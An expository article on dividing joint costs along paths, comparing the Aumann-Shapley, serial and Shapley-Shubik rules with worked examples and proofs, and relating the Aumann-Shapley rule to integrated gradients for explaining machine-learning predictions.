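# Serial cost sharing and the Aumann-Shapley rule: two paths for dividing a cost or explaining a prediction

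## What does it mean to divide a cost, or a prediction, along a path?

Cost sharing is a branch of economics and game theory that studies how the users of a joint facility should split its cost. A cost-sharing rule takes the amount each user demands and a function that gives the cost of any combination of demands. It returns a bill for each user, and the bills add up to the total cost. Two well-known examples are the Aumann-Shapley rule and the serial rule. Both increase the demands from zero to their final size and charge each user for the cost added as its own demand grows. They differ in how fast the demands grow relative to each other. Since 2017, the Aumann-Shapley rule has also been used, under the name integrated gradients, to divide a machine-learning model's prediction among its input features.

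*Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing* (Koster, 1998) sets out the standard model, in which $n$ participants jointly own a production facility. Participant $i$ wants $q_i$ units of a good that nobody else wants, and $C(q_1, \dots, q_n)$ is the cost of supplying everybody. Supplying nothing costs nothing. Dividing the joint cost is difficult unless it equals the sum of what each good would cost on its own, in which case each participant can pay for its own good.

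*An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems* (Samet, Tauman and Zang, 1984) gives an example with two depots and two destinations. Each depot holds 20 units and each destination needs 20. Shipping a unit from the first depot costs 10 to destination A and 15 to destination B. Shipping a unit from the second costs 1,000 to A and 1,500 to B. The cheapest plan is to ship the first depot's stock to B, for 300, and the second depot's to A, for 20,000. If each destination paid for its own shipments, A would pay 20,000 of the 20,300 total, even though it is cheaper to reach than B from either depot. A is supplied from the second depot only because supplying B from there would cost even more.

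### Charging for growth

Charging marginal cost for every unit can bring in more than the total cost. The marginal cost of good $i$ is the partial derivative $\partial C / \partial q_i$, the rate at which total cost rises as $q_i$ increases and all other demands stay the same. At the final demands in the depot example, marginal cost is 1,000 a unit for A and 1,005 for B. (One more unit for B comes from the first depot at 15, but it pushes a unit for A to the second depot, which adds 990.) Samet and colleagues calculate that those prices would bring in 40,100, nearly twice the actual cost. The total is too high because the prices are based on the last unit, and the early units were cheap.

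A path method charges marginal cost at every stage of the build-up. Suppose the facility starts at zero and reaches the full demands at time 1, and let $\gamma(t) = (\gamma_1(t), \dots, \gamma_n(t))$ be the amounts it supplies at time $t$. The curve $\gamma$ is the path. It starts at $(0, \dots, 0)$ and ends at $(q_1, \dots, q_n)$, and no amount ever shrinks on the way. During a very short time $dt$, participant $i$'s amount grows by $\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$. This growth raises the cost by the marginal cost of good $i$ at that point times the growth, and participant $i$ pays the increase. Adding up these small payments over the whole path gives a line integral, which is $i$'s cost share:

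$$\phi_i(q, C) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial q_i}(\gamma(t))\; \gamma_i'(t)\, dt$$

While participant $i$'s amount is constant, $\gamma_i'(t)$ is zero, so $i$ pays nothing for that part of the path, however fast the others' increases raise the cost.

The shares always add up to the total. By the chain rule, the total cost at time $t$ rises at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt} C(\gamma(t)) = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial C}{\partial q_i}(\gamma(t))\; \gamma_i'(t),$$

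and each term on the right is the rate at which one participant is paying. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $C(q) - C(0)$ on the left, which is just $C(q)$, and the sum of the shares on the right. This is the gradient theorem of calculus. It needs some care when the cost function has kinks. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, prove a version for functions whose steepness has an upper limit, provided that the function has derivatives at almost every point of the path. The proviso matters. With $C = \max(q_1, q_2)$ and demands of $(1, 1)$, the straight path runs along the kink for its whole length, the partial derivatives do not exist there, and the formula gives no answer.

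The choice of path does not affect the total, but it can change the split completely. Take two participants who each want one unit, with cost $C = q_1 q_2$. The marginal cost of the first good is $q_2$ and that of the second is $q_1$, so the shares are

$$\phi_1 = \int q_2 \, dq_1, \qquad \phi_2 = \int q_1 \, dq_2.$$

If we draw the path in a unit square with $q_1$ on the horizontal axis, the first participant's share is the area under the path and the second's is the area above it. The two areas add up to 1, the total cost. Lerma and Lucas use this picture to show how much the shares depend on the path. The diagonal gives each participant one half. The curve $q_2 = q_1^2$ lies below the diagonal and gives one third to the first participant and two thirds to the second. If the first demand reaches its full size before the second starts to grow, the path follows the bottom and right-hand edges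 of the square. The first participant then pays nothing and the second pays everything, even though both have asked for the same amount and the cost function is symmetric in their demands.

### The straight line and the average over orders

The Aumann-Shapley rule uses the straight line $\gamma(t) = tq$. All demands grow in proportion, so halfway through the process everybody has half of what they asked for. The path formula becomes

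$$\phi_i^{AS}(q, C) = q_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial q_i}(tq)\, dt.$$

The integral is a price per unit, equal to the average marginal cost of good $i$ as production scales up from nothing to $q$. It gives a sensible answer in the depot example. During the first half of the scaling up, the first depot can supply both destinations, and the marginal costs are 10 for A and 15 for B. During the second half they are 1,000 and 1,005. The averages are 505 and 510 a unit, so the bills are 10,100 for A and 10,200 for B. The bills add up to 20,300, and A pays slightly less than B.

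The rule is named after Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, who developed the underlying theory in 1974 for games with a continuum of players, each too small to affect the outcome alone. Its first practical use was in telephone billing at Cornell University. In *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978) sought rates for a service supplied in bulk but paid for by many small users, and required the rates to be fair and to cover all costs.

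An older proposal lets each demand arrive all at once. Shapley had published his value for games with finitely many players in 1953, and Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, recalls suggesting in 1962 that firms could read Shapley's axioms as accounting conventions and use them to assign joint costs. In the resulting Shapley-Shubik rule the participants arrive one after another, and each pays what its whole demand adds to the cost of those already there. The rule then averages over all $n!$ possible orders. Write $N$ for the set of all participants and $q_S$ for the demands when only the members of a group $S$ are present and everyone else's demand is zero. The share is

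$$\phi_i^{SS}(q, C) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[C(q_{S \cup \{i\}}) - C(q_S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Each order is a path along the edges of the box from zero to $q$, so the Shapley-Shubik rule is an average of path methods. For the product $q_1 q_2$, one order charges everything to participant 1 and the other charges everything to participant 2, so on average each is charged half, as on the diagonal.

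In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) prove that the straight line and the average over orders give the same shares exactly when the function is the sum of two parts. In one part, no term raises any variable above the first power, and the other is a sum of functions of single variables. The shares differ for $C = \min(q_1, q_2)$ with demands of 1 and 3. Along the straight line, the first amount is always the smaller one, so only its growth adds to the cost, and the first participant pays the whole 1. In the average over orders, whoever arrives second triggers the cost, so each pays one half. Sun and Sundararajan also show that if each demand arrives in many small instalments, in random order, the paths concentrate around the straight line. As the instalments shrink, the average tends to the Aumann-Shapley shares, provided the cost function is regular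 enough.

The serial rule also charges marginal cost along a path, but on its path all demands grow at the same speed and each stops when it reaches its target.

### What the basic axioms require

The literature compares rules by axioms, which are properties that a reasonable rule ought to have. Four of them are common. Completeness requires the shares to add up to the total cost. Additivity requires participants to pay the same whether they split one combined bill or split its components separately. If $C$ is the cost of construction and $D$ the cost of maintenance, then $\phi_i(q, C + D) = \phi_i(q, C) + \phi_i(q, D)$. The dummy axiom requires that a participant whose demand never affects the cost pay nothing. Symmetry applies to two participants who are interchangeable in the cost function, meaning that swapping their amounts never changes the cost. If they ask for the same amount, they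 must pay the same.

Dividing a cost along any path satisfies the first three axioms. Completeness follows from the gradient theorem. Additivity holds because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and the dummy axiom holds because the marginal cost of an irrelevant demand is zero everywhere. When $C$ is a sum of separate costs $C_1(q_1) + \dots + C_n(q_n)$, these three axioms determine everyone's bill, so all paths give the same bills. Additivity lets us divide each $C_j$ separately, the dummy axiom means that only $j$ pays for it, and completeness means that $j$ pays all of it.

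When demands interact, the axioms allow many more methods. *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (Friedman, 2004) gives a direct proof that additive cost-sharing methods are sums of path methods. An earlier paper by Friedman states that every additive method satisfying the dummy axiom is a weighted average of path methods, possibly infinitely many. Additivity and dummy therefore require a path method or an average of path methods, but they don't determine which paths to use. Symmetry rules out lopsided choices such as the curve $q_2 = q_1^2$. It allows the straight line and the serial path, because both increase the quantities of interchangeable participants with equal demands together. It also allows the average over orders, which treats every order alike.

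### From costs to predictions

In machine learning, an attribution method explains one output of a model by giving each input feature a score. This is nearly the same mathematical problem as cost sharing, and each term in one has a counterpart in the other.

| Cost sharing | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Participant $i$ | Feature $i$ |
| Cost function $C$ | Model output $F$ |
| Zero demand | Baseline input $x'$ |
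| Demand $q_i$ | Displacement from the baseline, $x_i - x_i'$ |
| Cost share | Attribution score |
| Total cost $C(q)$ | Change in output, $F(x) - F(x')$ |
| Additivity | Linearity (which also covers scaling) |
| Aumann-Shapley rule | Integrated gradients |
| Shapley-Shubik rule | Baseline Shapley |

The baseline is an input that stands for the absence of the features, such as an all-black image for a model that recognises objects. The name in the last row comes from *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020). Sundararajan and Najmi switch features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and average over the orders.

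Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients because the gradient at the input, the counterpart of marginal cost at the final demands, can miss a feature altogether. Their example is a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a method that looks only there gives the feature no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 has produced the entire output. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

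$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\, dt$$

With the baseline at zero, this is the Aumann-Shapley formula with $F$ in place of $C$, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge the debt.

An example from Sun and Sundararajan applies the formula from a starting point other than zero. A firm buys a good abroad, and its spending is the product of the quantity, the foreign price and the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, the quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. The straight-line path attributes about 8.6 of the increase of 86 to the quantity, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate.

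Sun and Sundararajan name two differences between attribution and cost sharing. Attribution explains a change between two arbitrary points, while cost sharing always starts from zero demand. Cost-sharing theory also usually assumes that cost never falls as demand rises, but a model's output may well fall as a feature grows. A negative score can therefore be informative in attribution, where it marks a feature that lowered the output, even though a negative bill would make little sense.

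Predictions, like costs, can be divided along different paths. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that symmetry makes the straight line the only acceptable single path, but Lerma and Lucas later showed that this claim was too strong. In cost sharing, Friedman and Moulin's *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* had already separated the Aumann-Shapley, serial and Shapley-Shubik rules by adding requirements beyond additivity and dummy. It remains an open question, for both costs and predictions, which further requirements favor the straight line and which favor the serial path.

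## How does the serial rule divide a cost?

The serial rule came out of research on congestion in computer networks. Around 1990 Scott Shenker, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, was looking for a good way to run a network switch whose users care only about their own service. Packets of data that arrive while the switch is busy wait in a queue, so each user's traffic delays everybody else's. The average length of the queue depends only on the total traffic, but the order in which the switch handles packets determines how long each user's packets wait.

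Shenker's *Making Greed Work in Networks* analyses a single switch where packets arrive at random. When traffic takes up a fraction $R$ of the switch's capacity, the queue holds $R/(1-R)$ packets on average, which climbs steeply as $R$ approaches 1. Suppose three users take up 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 of the capacity. The average queue is then $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ packets. If the switch handles packets in order of arrival, each user's part of the queue is proportional to its traffic, which gives 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 packets.

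Shenker's alternative, Fair Share, sorts the traffic into priority classes. The top class contains the first 0.1 of each user's traffic. The middle class contains the next 0.1 from the second and third users, and the bottom class contains the last 0.1 from the third user. A packet in a higher class goes ahead of one in a lower class, even if the switch has already started on the lower one. The top class therefore moves as if there were no other traffic. It takes up 0.3 of the capacity and has a queue of $0.3/0.7$, or about 0.43 packets, which is 0.14 per user. The top two classes together take up 0.5 of the capacity and have a queue of 1 packet, so the middle class adds 0.57, or 0.29 for each of its two users. The bottom class adds another 0.5, all from the third user. The users end up with 0.14, 0.43 and 0.93 packets.

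Moulin and Shenker (1992), in *Serial Cost Sharing*, applied the same division to the cost of producing any good and gave it its present name. (They also proved that, when marginal cost rises, it leads self-interested users to a unique equilibrium.)

### The formula for a single good

Moulin and Shenker's formula is for homogeneous goods, where cost depends only on total demand. We can then write $C(q) = c(q_1 + \dots + q_n)$, where $c(y)$ is the cost of producing $y$ units. We number the participants from smallest to largest demand, so that $q_1 \le q_2 \le \dots \le q_n$.

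1. Work out the cost if everybody wanted only $q_1$, which is $c(nq_1)$. Everybody pays $1/n$ of it. Participant 1 now has its full demand and pays nothing more.
2. Work out the cost if everybody else wanted $q_2$. Total output is then $q_1 + (n-1)q_2$. The remaining $n-1$ participants split the increase in cost equally, and participant 2 is finished.
3. Raise the remaining $n-2$ participants to $q_3$, split the increase among them, and carry on until only the largest demand is left. Participant $n$ pays the whole of the last increase.

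Let $s_k = q_1 + \dots + q_{k-1} + (n-k+1)q_k$ be total output at the end of step $k$, and let $s_0 = 0$. Participant $i$ takes part in the first $i$ steps, so its share is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{c(s_k) - c(s_{k-1})}{n-k+1}.$$

For example, three participants demand 1, 2 and 3 units, and producing $y$ units costs $c(y) = y^2$. Marginal cost rises with output, and the total cost is $6^2 = 36$.

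| Step | Total output | Increase in cost | Who splits it | Each pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 3 | 9 | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 to 5 | 16 | 2 and 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 to 6 | 11 | 3 | 11 |

The serial shares are 3, 11 and 22.

The Aumann-Shapley rule takes a very simple form here. With a homogeneous good, an extra unit for one participant costs the same as an extra unit for any other, so at each point on the straight line everybody faces the same marginal cost. Write $Q$ for the sum of the demands. The price per unit is

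$$\int_0^1 c'(tQ)\, dt = \frac{c(Q)}{Q},$$

which is just the average cost. In the example it is $36/6 = 6$, so the participants pay 6, 12 and 18.

Now let the cost be $c(y) = \sqrt{y}$, so marginal cost falls as output rises. Total output at the end of each step is still 3, 5 and 6, but the costs are 1.73, 2.24 and 2.45.

| Cost and rule | Demand 1 | Demand 2 | Demand 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y^2$, serial | 3 | 11 | 22 |
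| $y^2$, Aumann-Shapley | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| $\sqrt{y}$, serial | 0.58 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| $\sqrt{y}$, Aumann-Shapley | 0.41 | 0.82 | 1.22 |

The smallest participant does better under the serial rule than under the Aumann-Shapley rule when marginal cost rises, and worse when it falls, because the serial rule meets small demands early in production. With $c(y) = y^2$, a participant's first unit costs 3, its second 8 and its third 11. Someone who wants only one unit gets it while production is still cheap, and those who want more pay for the expensive later units. With $c(y) = \sqrt{y}$, the three units cost 0.58, 0.25 and 0.21, so someone who wants only one unit buys it when production is most expensive. The Aumann-Shapley rule spreads everybody's purchases over the whole of production, so everybody pays the same price per unit.

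In general, the smallest participant pays $c(nq_1)/n$ under the serial rule, which is $q_1$ times the average cost of producing $nq_1$ units. Under the Aumann-Shapley rule, it pays $q_1$ times the average cost of producing $Q$ units. Since nobody wants less than $q_1$, $nq_1$ can't be larger than $Q$. The two shares are equal if all the demands are the same. Otherwise, the serial share is lower if marginal cost rises, because average cost then rises too, and higher if marginal cost falls.

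De Frutos (1998), in *Decreasing Serial Cost Sharing under Economies of Scale*, argues that average-cost pricing charges small participants too little when costs fall with scale, because the largest participant contributes most to the savings from joint production but can end up with the smallest saving. This happens under the Aumann-Shapley rule in the square-root example, where participant 3 would pay 1.73 alone and saves 0.51, while the other two save about 0.6 each. Under the serial rule, participant 3 saves 0.69, more than either of the others.

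For such costs, de Frutos proposes a decreasing serial rule, which starts from the largest demand. Participant $n$ pays $c(nq_n)/n$, and each other participant's share depends only on its own demand and larger ones. Hougaard and Østerdal (2007), in *Decreasing Serial Cost Sharing*, note that this rule guarantees non-negative shares only when the cost function is concave. With $c(y) = y^2$ and demands of 1, 2 and 3, participant 1 would receive a subsidy of 2.

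### The path for different goods

Splitting each increase equally makes sense when all participants want the same good. If one wants water and another wants electricity, an extra unit for one may cost far more than an extra unit for the other. Friedman and Moulin extended the serial rule to this case by keeping the order of production and charging each participant the marginal cost of its own good. Sprumont (2010), in *An Axiomatization of the Serial Cost‐Sharing Method*, later derived this version from a new set of axioms.

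If every amount grows by one unit per unit of time, then at time $t$ a participant has received $t$ units, or its full demand if that is smaller. The path is therefore

$$\gamma(t) = \bigl(\min(t, q_1), \dots, \min(t, q_n)\bigr),$$

and it ends when $t$ reaches the largest demand. Participant $i$'s amount grows at speed 1 until time $q_i$ and then stops, so the general path formula becomes

$$\phi_i(q, C) = \int_0^{q_i} \frac{\partial C}{\partial q_i}\bigl(\min(t, q_1), \dots, \min(t, q_n)\bigr)\, dt.$$

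*Monotonic Preference Aggregation Mechanisms for Buying a Shareable Resource* (Kamble and Walrand, 2018) describes the path as a series of straight segments from $(0, \dots, 0)$ to $(q_1, \dots, q_1)$, then to $(q_1, q_2, \dots, q_2)$, and so on. For three goods, there are three segments.

| Time | Point on the path | Who is paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to $q_1$ | $(t, t, t)$ | 1, 2 and 3 |
| $q_1$ to $q_2$ | $(q_1, t, t)$ | 2 and 3 |
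| $q_2$ to $q_3$ | $(q_1, q_2, t)$ | 3 |

Suppose $C = q_1 q_2 q_3$, again with demands of 1, 2 and 3. The marginal cost of each good is the product of the other two amounts. On the first segment, every good's marginal cost is $t^2$, so each participant pays $\int_0^1 t^2\,dt = 1/3$. On the second segment, the marginal cost of goods 2 and 3 is $1 \cdot t$, so participants 2 and 3 each pay $3/2$. On the last segment, the marginal cost of good 3 is $1 \cdot 2 = 2$, so participant 3 pays 2 for its final unit. The shares are $1/3$, $11/6$ and $23/6$, which add up to 6. The Aumann-Shapley rule charges each participant 2, although participant 3 demands three times as much as participant 1.

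The formula for a single good follows from this one. If $C(q) = c(q_1 + \dots + q_n)$, every good has the same marginal cost, $c'$ at the current total output. During segment $k$, participants 1 to $k-1$ have stopped and the other $n-k+1$ have $t$ units each. Each of these pays

$$\int_{q_{k-1}}^{q_k} c'\bigl(q_1 + \dots + q_{k-1} + (n-k+1)t\bigr)\, dt = \frac{c(s_k) - c(s_{k-1})}{n-k+1},$$

with $q_0 = 0$. The division by $n-k+1$ comes from the chain rule, because total output grows $n-k+1$ times as fast as any one participant's amount. Adding up the segments in which participant $i$ is still growing gives Moulin and Shenker's sum.

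The depot example of Samet, Tauman and Zang shows how much the two rules can differ. In the original version, destinations A and B each need 20 units. The serial path is the straight line when all demands are equal, so the two rules give the same bills. Suppose instead that A needs only 10 units and B still needs 20. The cheapest plan sends all 20 units from the first depot to B and supplies A from the expensive second depot, for a total cost of 10,300.

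On the serial path, both demands grow to 10 units while the first depot can still supply everything. The marginal costs are 10 for A and 15 for B, so A pays 100 and B pays 150. A's demand is now met. Each of B's remaining 10 units moves one of A's units to the second depot and costs 1,005, as in the original version. B pays for all of them, which brings its bill to 10,200. On the straight line, the first depot runs out two-thirds of the way along, before either demand is met. The average marginal costs are 340 for A and 345 for B, so the bills are 3,400 and 6,900.

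The two rules attribute the shortage of cheap stock differently. The serial rule charges B for everything B wants beyond A's demand, because there would have been enough cheap stock if B had wanted only as much as A. The Aumann-Shapley rule charges both of them for the last third of their demands, because there would also have been enough if both had cut their demands by a third.

### Why larger demands don't affect a share

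Under the serial rule, a participant's payment doesn't depend on how far larger demands exceed its own. The integral for participant $i$'s share runs only from 0 to $q_i$. If another participant $j$ has $q_j \ge q_i$, then $t \le q_i \le q_j$ at every time $t$ in that range, so $\min(t, q_j) = t$. Participant $i$ therefore pays the same whether $q_j$ equals $q_i$ or is a thousand times larger. This holds for any cost function for which the path formula makes sense, whether marginal cost rises or falls.

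Suppose participant 3 in the example with $c(y) = y^2$ raises its demand from 3 to 10. Total cost rises from 36 to 169. The serial shares change from 3, 11 and 22 to 3, 11 and 155, so participant 3 pays for the entire increase. Under the Aumann-Shapley rule, the price per unit rises from 6 to 13 and the bills become 13, 26 and 130, so participant 1 pays more than twice as much for the same single unit.

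Shenker wanted this protection for the switch. If the third user's traffic grows from 0.3 to 0.65 of the capacity, total traffic is 0.95 and the average queue goes from 1.5 packets to 19. With service in order of arrival, the first user's part of the queue rises from 0.25 packets to 2, even though its traffic hasn't changed. Under Fair Share, the first user's part stays at 0.14 packets, because all the added traffic is in the bottom class and can't delay traffic in the classes above.

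The property also shows up in what participants pay for a little more. Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden, in *Worst-Case Efficiency Analysis of Queueing Disciplines*, calculate this marginal charge for four users and a cost of $y^2$. Under the serial rule, from the smallest user to the largest, it is

$$8q_1, \qquad 2q_1 + 6q_2, \qquad 2q_1 + 2q_2 + 4q_3, \qquad 2q_1 + 2q_2 + 2q_3 + 2q_4.$$

Under the serial rule, no user's marginal charge depends on demands larger than the user's own. Under average-cost pricing, user $i$'s marginal charge is $Q + q_i$, so it depends on everyone's demand. The largest user's marginal charge under the serial rule is $2Q$, the marginal cost of production, so that user pays the full cost of any further increase in its own demand.

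The serial rule protects participants only from increases in demands larger than their own. Participant 3's bill depends on all the demands, and if participant 1 asked for more, both of the others would pay more when marginal cost rises. The rule also doesn't fully protect participants from newcomers. If a fourth participant with a demand of 3 joins the example with $c(y) = y^2$, the first step costs $4^2 = 16$ instead of 9, and participant 1 pays 4 instead of 3. Participant 1's bill rises with the newcomer's demand until that demand reaches 1, then stays at 4.

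There is still a limit on how much the others can add to a bill. For a homogeneous good, participant $i$ pays a price of $c'\bigl(\sum_j \min(t, q_j)\bigr)$ at time $t$, and the sum inside can't be larger than $nt$. If marginal cost rises, the price is at most $c'(nt)$. Integrating up to $q_i$ gives

$$\phi_i \le \int_0^{q_i} c'(nt)\, dt = \frac{c(nq_i)}{n}.$$

The right-hand side is what $i$ would pay if everybody had the same demand as $i$. De Frutos calls it the unanimity cost bound. In the three-person example, participant 2 pays 11, and would pay 12 if everybody wanted 2 units. Average-cost pricing can exceed this bound. In the same example, it charges participant 1 a total of 6, while the bound is 3. When marginal cost falls, the inequality reverses and the bound becomes a minimum. The small participant then gets no benefit from the others' large orders under the serial rule. If participant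 3 raises demand from 3 to 10 with $c(y) = \sqrt{y}$, participant 1's bill falls from 0.41 to 0.28 under the Aumann-Shapley rule but stays at 0.58 under the serial rule.

### Sharing a cost and rationing a good

The simpler problem of rationing leads to the same rules. Suppose several people, such as the creditors of a bankrupt firm, have claims on a good, and there isn't enough to satisfy them all. A rationing method determines how much each person gets for any available amount. Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, reviews research on both problems and emphasises that, loosely speaking, every additive cost-sharing method is the integral of a rationing method.

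To see how this works, let the claims be the demands $q_1, \dots, q_n$ and let the available amount $y$ grow from zero until it covers all of them. At each moment the rationing method gives participant $i$ some amount $r_i(y)$. These amounts start at zero and end at the full demands, so they trace out a path. If the good is homogeneous, the next small quantity $dy$ costs $c'(y)\,dy$ to produce, and the participants pay for it in proportion to how much of it each receives:

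$$\phi_i = \int_0^Q c'(y)\, dr_i(y).$$

Moulin matches three familiar rationing methods to the three cost-sharing rules. The table shows how each method divides 4 units among people with claims of 1, 2 and 3.

| Rationing method | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Cost-sharing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to claims | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 | Aumann-Shapley |
| Equally, but nobody gets more than its claim | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Serial |
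| Random priority (average) | 0.67 | 1.17 | 2.17 | Shapley-Shubik |

Proportional division gives everybody the same fraction of their claim, so the path is the straight line. Capped equal division gives everybody the same amount until the smallest claim is met, then divides the rest equally among the others. This is the serial path, parameterized by the total amount produced instead of time. Random priority puts the claimants in a random order and gives each its full claim until the good runs out. With 4 units and the order 3, 1, 2, for instance, they get 3 units, 1 unit and nothing. Each order gives a path along the edges of the box from zero to $q$, as in the Shapley-Shubik rule.

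With $c(y) = \sqrt{y}$, the Shapley-Shubik shares are 0.50, 0.83 and 1.12, so the smallest and largest participants pay between their serial and Aumann-Shapley shares. With $c(y) = y^2$, the Shapley-Shubik shares are 6, 12 and 18, the same as the Aumann-Shapley shares. The square of total demand meets Sun and Sundararajan's condition for the Shapley-Shubik and Aumann-Shapley rules to agree, because it consists of squares of individual demands and products of two different demands.

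When the goods are different, random priority requires us to calculate the bills for each order and then average them. Averaging the amounts first and charging along the resulting path can give a different answer. For example, with two demands of 1 and a cost of $C = q_1^2 q_2$, the average amounts follow the diagonal, and charging along it gives shares of $2/3$ and $1/3$. Averaging the bills instead gives the Shapley-Shubik shares of one half each, because whoever arrives second pays the whole cost of 1.

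A larger demand has different effects in the two problems. If the person with a claim of 3 raises it to 10 while there are still only 4 units, proportional division increases that person's portion from 2 units to about 3.1 and leaves less for the others. Capped equal division still gives the three people 1, 1.5 and 1.5 units.

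## Can asking for more make a participant pay less?

Demand monotonicity is the requirement that a participant who asks for more doesn't pay less. Truchon and Téjédo (2002), in *Monotonicity and Bounds for Cost Shares under the Path Serial Rule*, define it by comparing two problems with the same cost function, which never falls as demands rise. If $q_i \le q_i'$ and everyone else's demand is the same in both problems, then

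$$\phi_i(q, C) \le \phi_i(q', C).$$

The condition restricts only participant $i$'s own bill, so the other bills may go up or down. It makes sense only if total cost never falls as demand grows, because a participant whose extra unit lowered that cost would deserve a smaller bill.

The Shapley-Shubik rule always has this property. In every order, participant $i$ pays $C(q_{S \cup \{i\}}) - C(q_S)$. A larger $q_i$ can only raise the first term and has no effect on the second. The Aumann-Shapley rule also has this property when the good is homogeneous. Participant $i$ then pays the fraction $q_i/Q$ of the total cost $c(Q)$, and asking for more raises the fraction without lowering the cost. But when the goods differ, a participant's Aumann-Shapley bill can fall when they ask for more.

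### How the straight line lowers a bill

Take two participants and the cost function

$$C(q_1, q_2) = \frac{q_1 q_2}{q_1 + q_2}, \qquad C(0,0) = 0.$$

There is no cost unless both participants want something. The marginal cost of good 1 is $\left(\frac{q_2}{q_1+q_2}\right)^2$, which is never negative, so total cost never falls when participant 1 asks for more. This marginal cost depends only on the ratio of the two amounts. The ratio stays the same all the way along a straight line from zero, so participant 1 pays the same price for every unit. If participant 2 wants one unit, participant 1's Aumann-Shapley share is

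$$\phi_1^{AS} = \frac{q_1}{(1+q_1)^2}.$$

| Demand $q_1$ | Total cost | Aumann-Shapley, participant 1 | Aumann-Shapley, participant 2 | Serial, participant 1 | Serial, participant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 5/12 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/16 | 9/16 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Under the Aumann-Shapley rule, participant 1 pays less for two units than for one, and even less for three. It pays the same for two units as for half a unit. As its demand grows without limit, its bill tends to zero and participant 2's tends to 1.

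The bill falls because a larger $q_1$ tilts the whole line, which lowers the price of the units that participant 1 was already buying. Good 1 is cheaper when there is less of good 2. When $q_1 = 1$, the two amounts grow at the same rate, and the price is 1/4 per unit. When $q_1 = 2$, participant 2 has only half a unit by the time participant 1 has one, and the price is 1/9. When $q_1 = 3$, participant 2 has only a third of a unit at that stage, and the price is 1/16.

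We can separate the cost of the extra units from the repricing of the old ones. Let $s$ be the amount participant 1 has received so far. Participant 2 then has $s q_2/q_1$, so

$$\phi_1^{AS} = \int_0^{q_1} \frac{\partial C}{\partial q_1}\!\left(s, \frac{s q_2}{q_1}\right) ds.$$

Differentiating with respect to $q_1$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \phi_1^{AS}}{\partial q_1} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial q_1}(q_1, q_2) \;-\; \int_0^{q_1} \frac{s q_2}{q_1^2}\, \frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial q_1 \partial q_2}\!\left(s, \frac{s q_2}{q_1}\right) ds.$$

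The first term is the marginal cost at the final demands, which participant 1 pays for a small increase in its demand. The second is what participant 1 saves on its earlier units, because participant 2 has now received less when each of them is added. At $q_1 = 2$ in the example, the first term is 3/27 and the second is 4/27, so participant 1's bill falls when it asks for slightly more.

The saving is positive only if one good's marginal cost tends to rise with the amount of the other. A cost function is submodular if the marginal cost of each good never rises when the amounts of the other goods grow. Aumann-Shapley bills are then always demand monotonic, because the second term is zero or adds to the bill. The function in the example is supermodular, which means that the marginal cost of each good never falls when the amounts of the other goods grow.

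A more abrupt case is $C = \min(q_1, q_2)$, where the Aumann-Shapley rule charges the whole cost to whoever has the smaller demand. With $q_2 = 1$ again, participant 1 pays 0.9 if it wants 0.9 units and nothing if it wants 1.1.

The function $q_1q_2/(q_1+q_2)$ is not differentiable at zero. Its marginal costs there depend on the direction of approach, which is why straight lines with different slopes start at different prices. The example still holds because every path leaves zero immediately, and a single point contributes nothing to an integral. The marginal costs exist everywhere else on the path and lie between 0 and 1. Adding 0.01 to the denominator makes the function smooth at zero, and participant 1's bills become 0.249, 0.225 and 0.192, so they still fall.

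### Why a serial bill can't fall

On the serial path, both participants in the example first receive one unit at the same speed. Each good's marginal cost is 1/4 during this stage, so each participant pays 1/4. Participant 2 then stops. If participant 1 wants more, it continues alone at a marginal cost of $1/(1+t)^2$, and its bill is

$$\frac14 + \int_1^{q_1} \frac{dt}{(1+t)^2} = \frac34 - \frac{1}{1+q_1}.$$

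This gives the 1/4, 5/12 and 1/2 in the table. The first unit costs 1/4 in every row, and the second and third units add to the bill.

The general proof follows the same lines. Participant $i$'s serial share is an integral from time 0 to time $q_i$. Up to that time, $i$ has received $t$ units, and it would have received the same $t$ units if it had asked for $q_i' > q_i$. Nobody else's demand has changed, so the path up to time $q_i$ is the same in both cases. The larger demand only extends $i$'s part of it, so

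$$\phi_i(q', C) = \phi_i(q, C) + \int_{q_i}^{q_i'} \frac{\partial C}{\partial q_i}\bigl(\min(t, q_1'), \dots, \min(t, q_n')\bigr)\, dt.$$

The last term can't be negative, because marginal costs are never negative.

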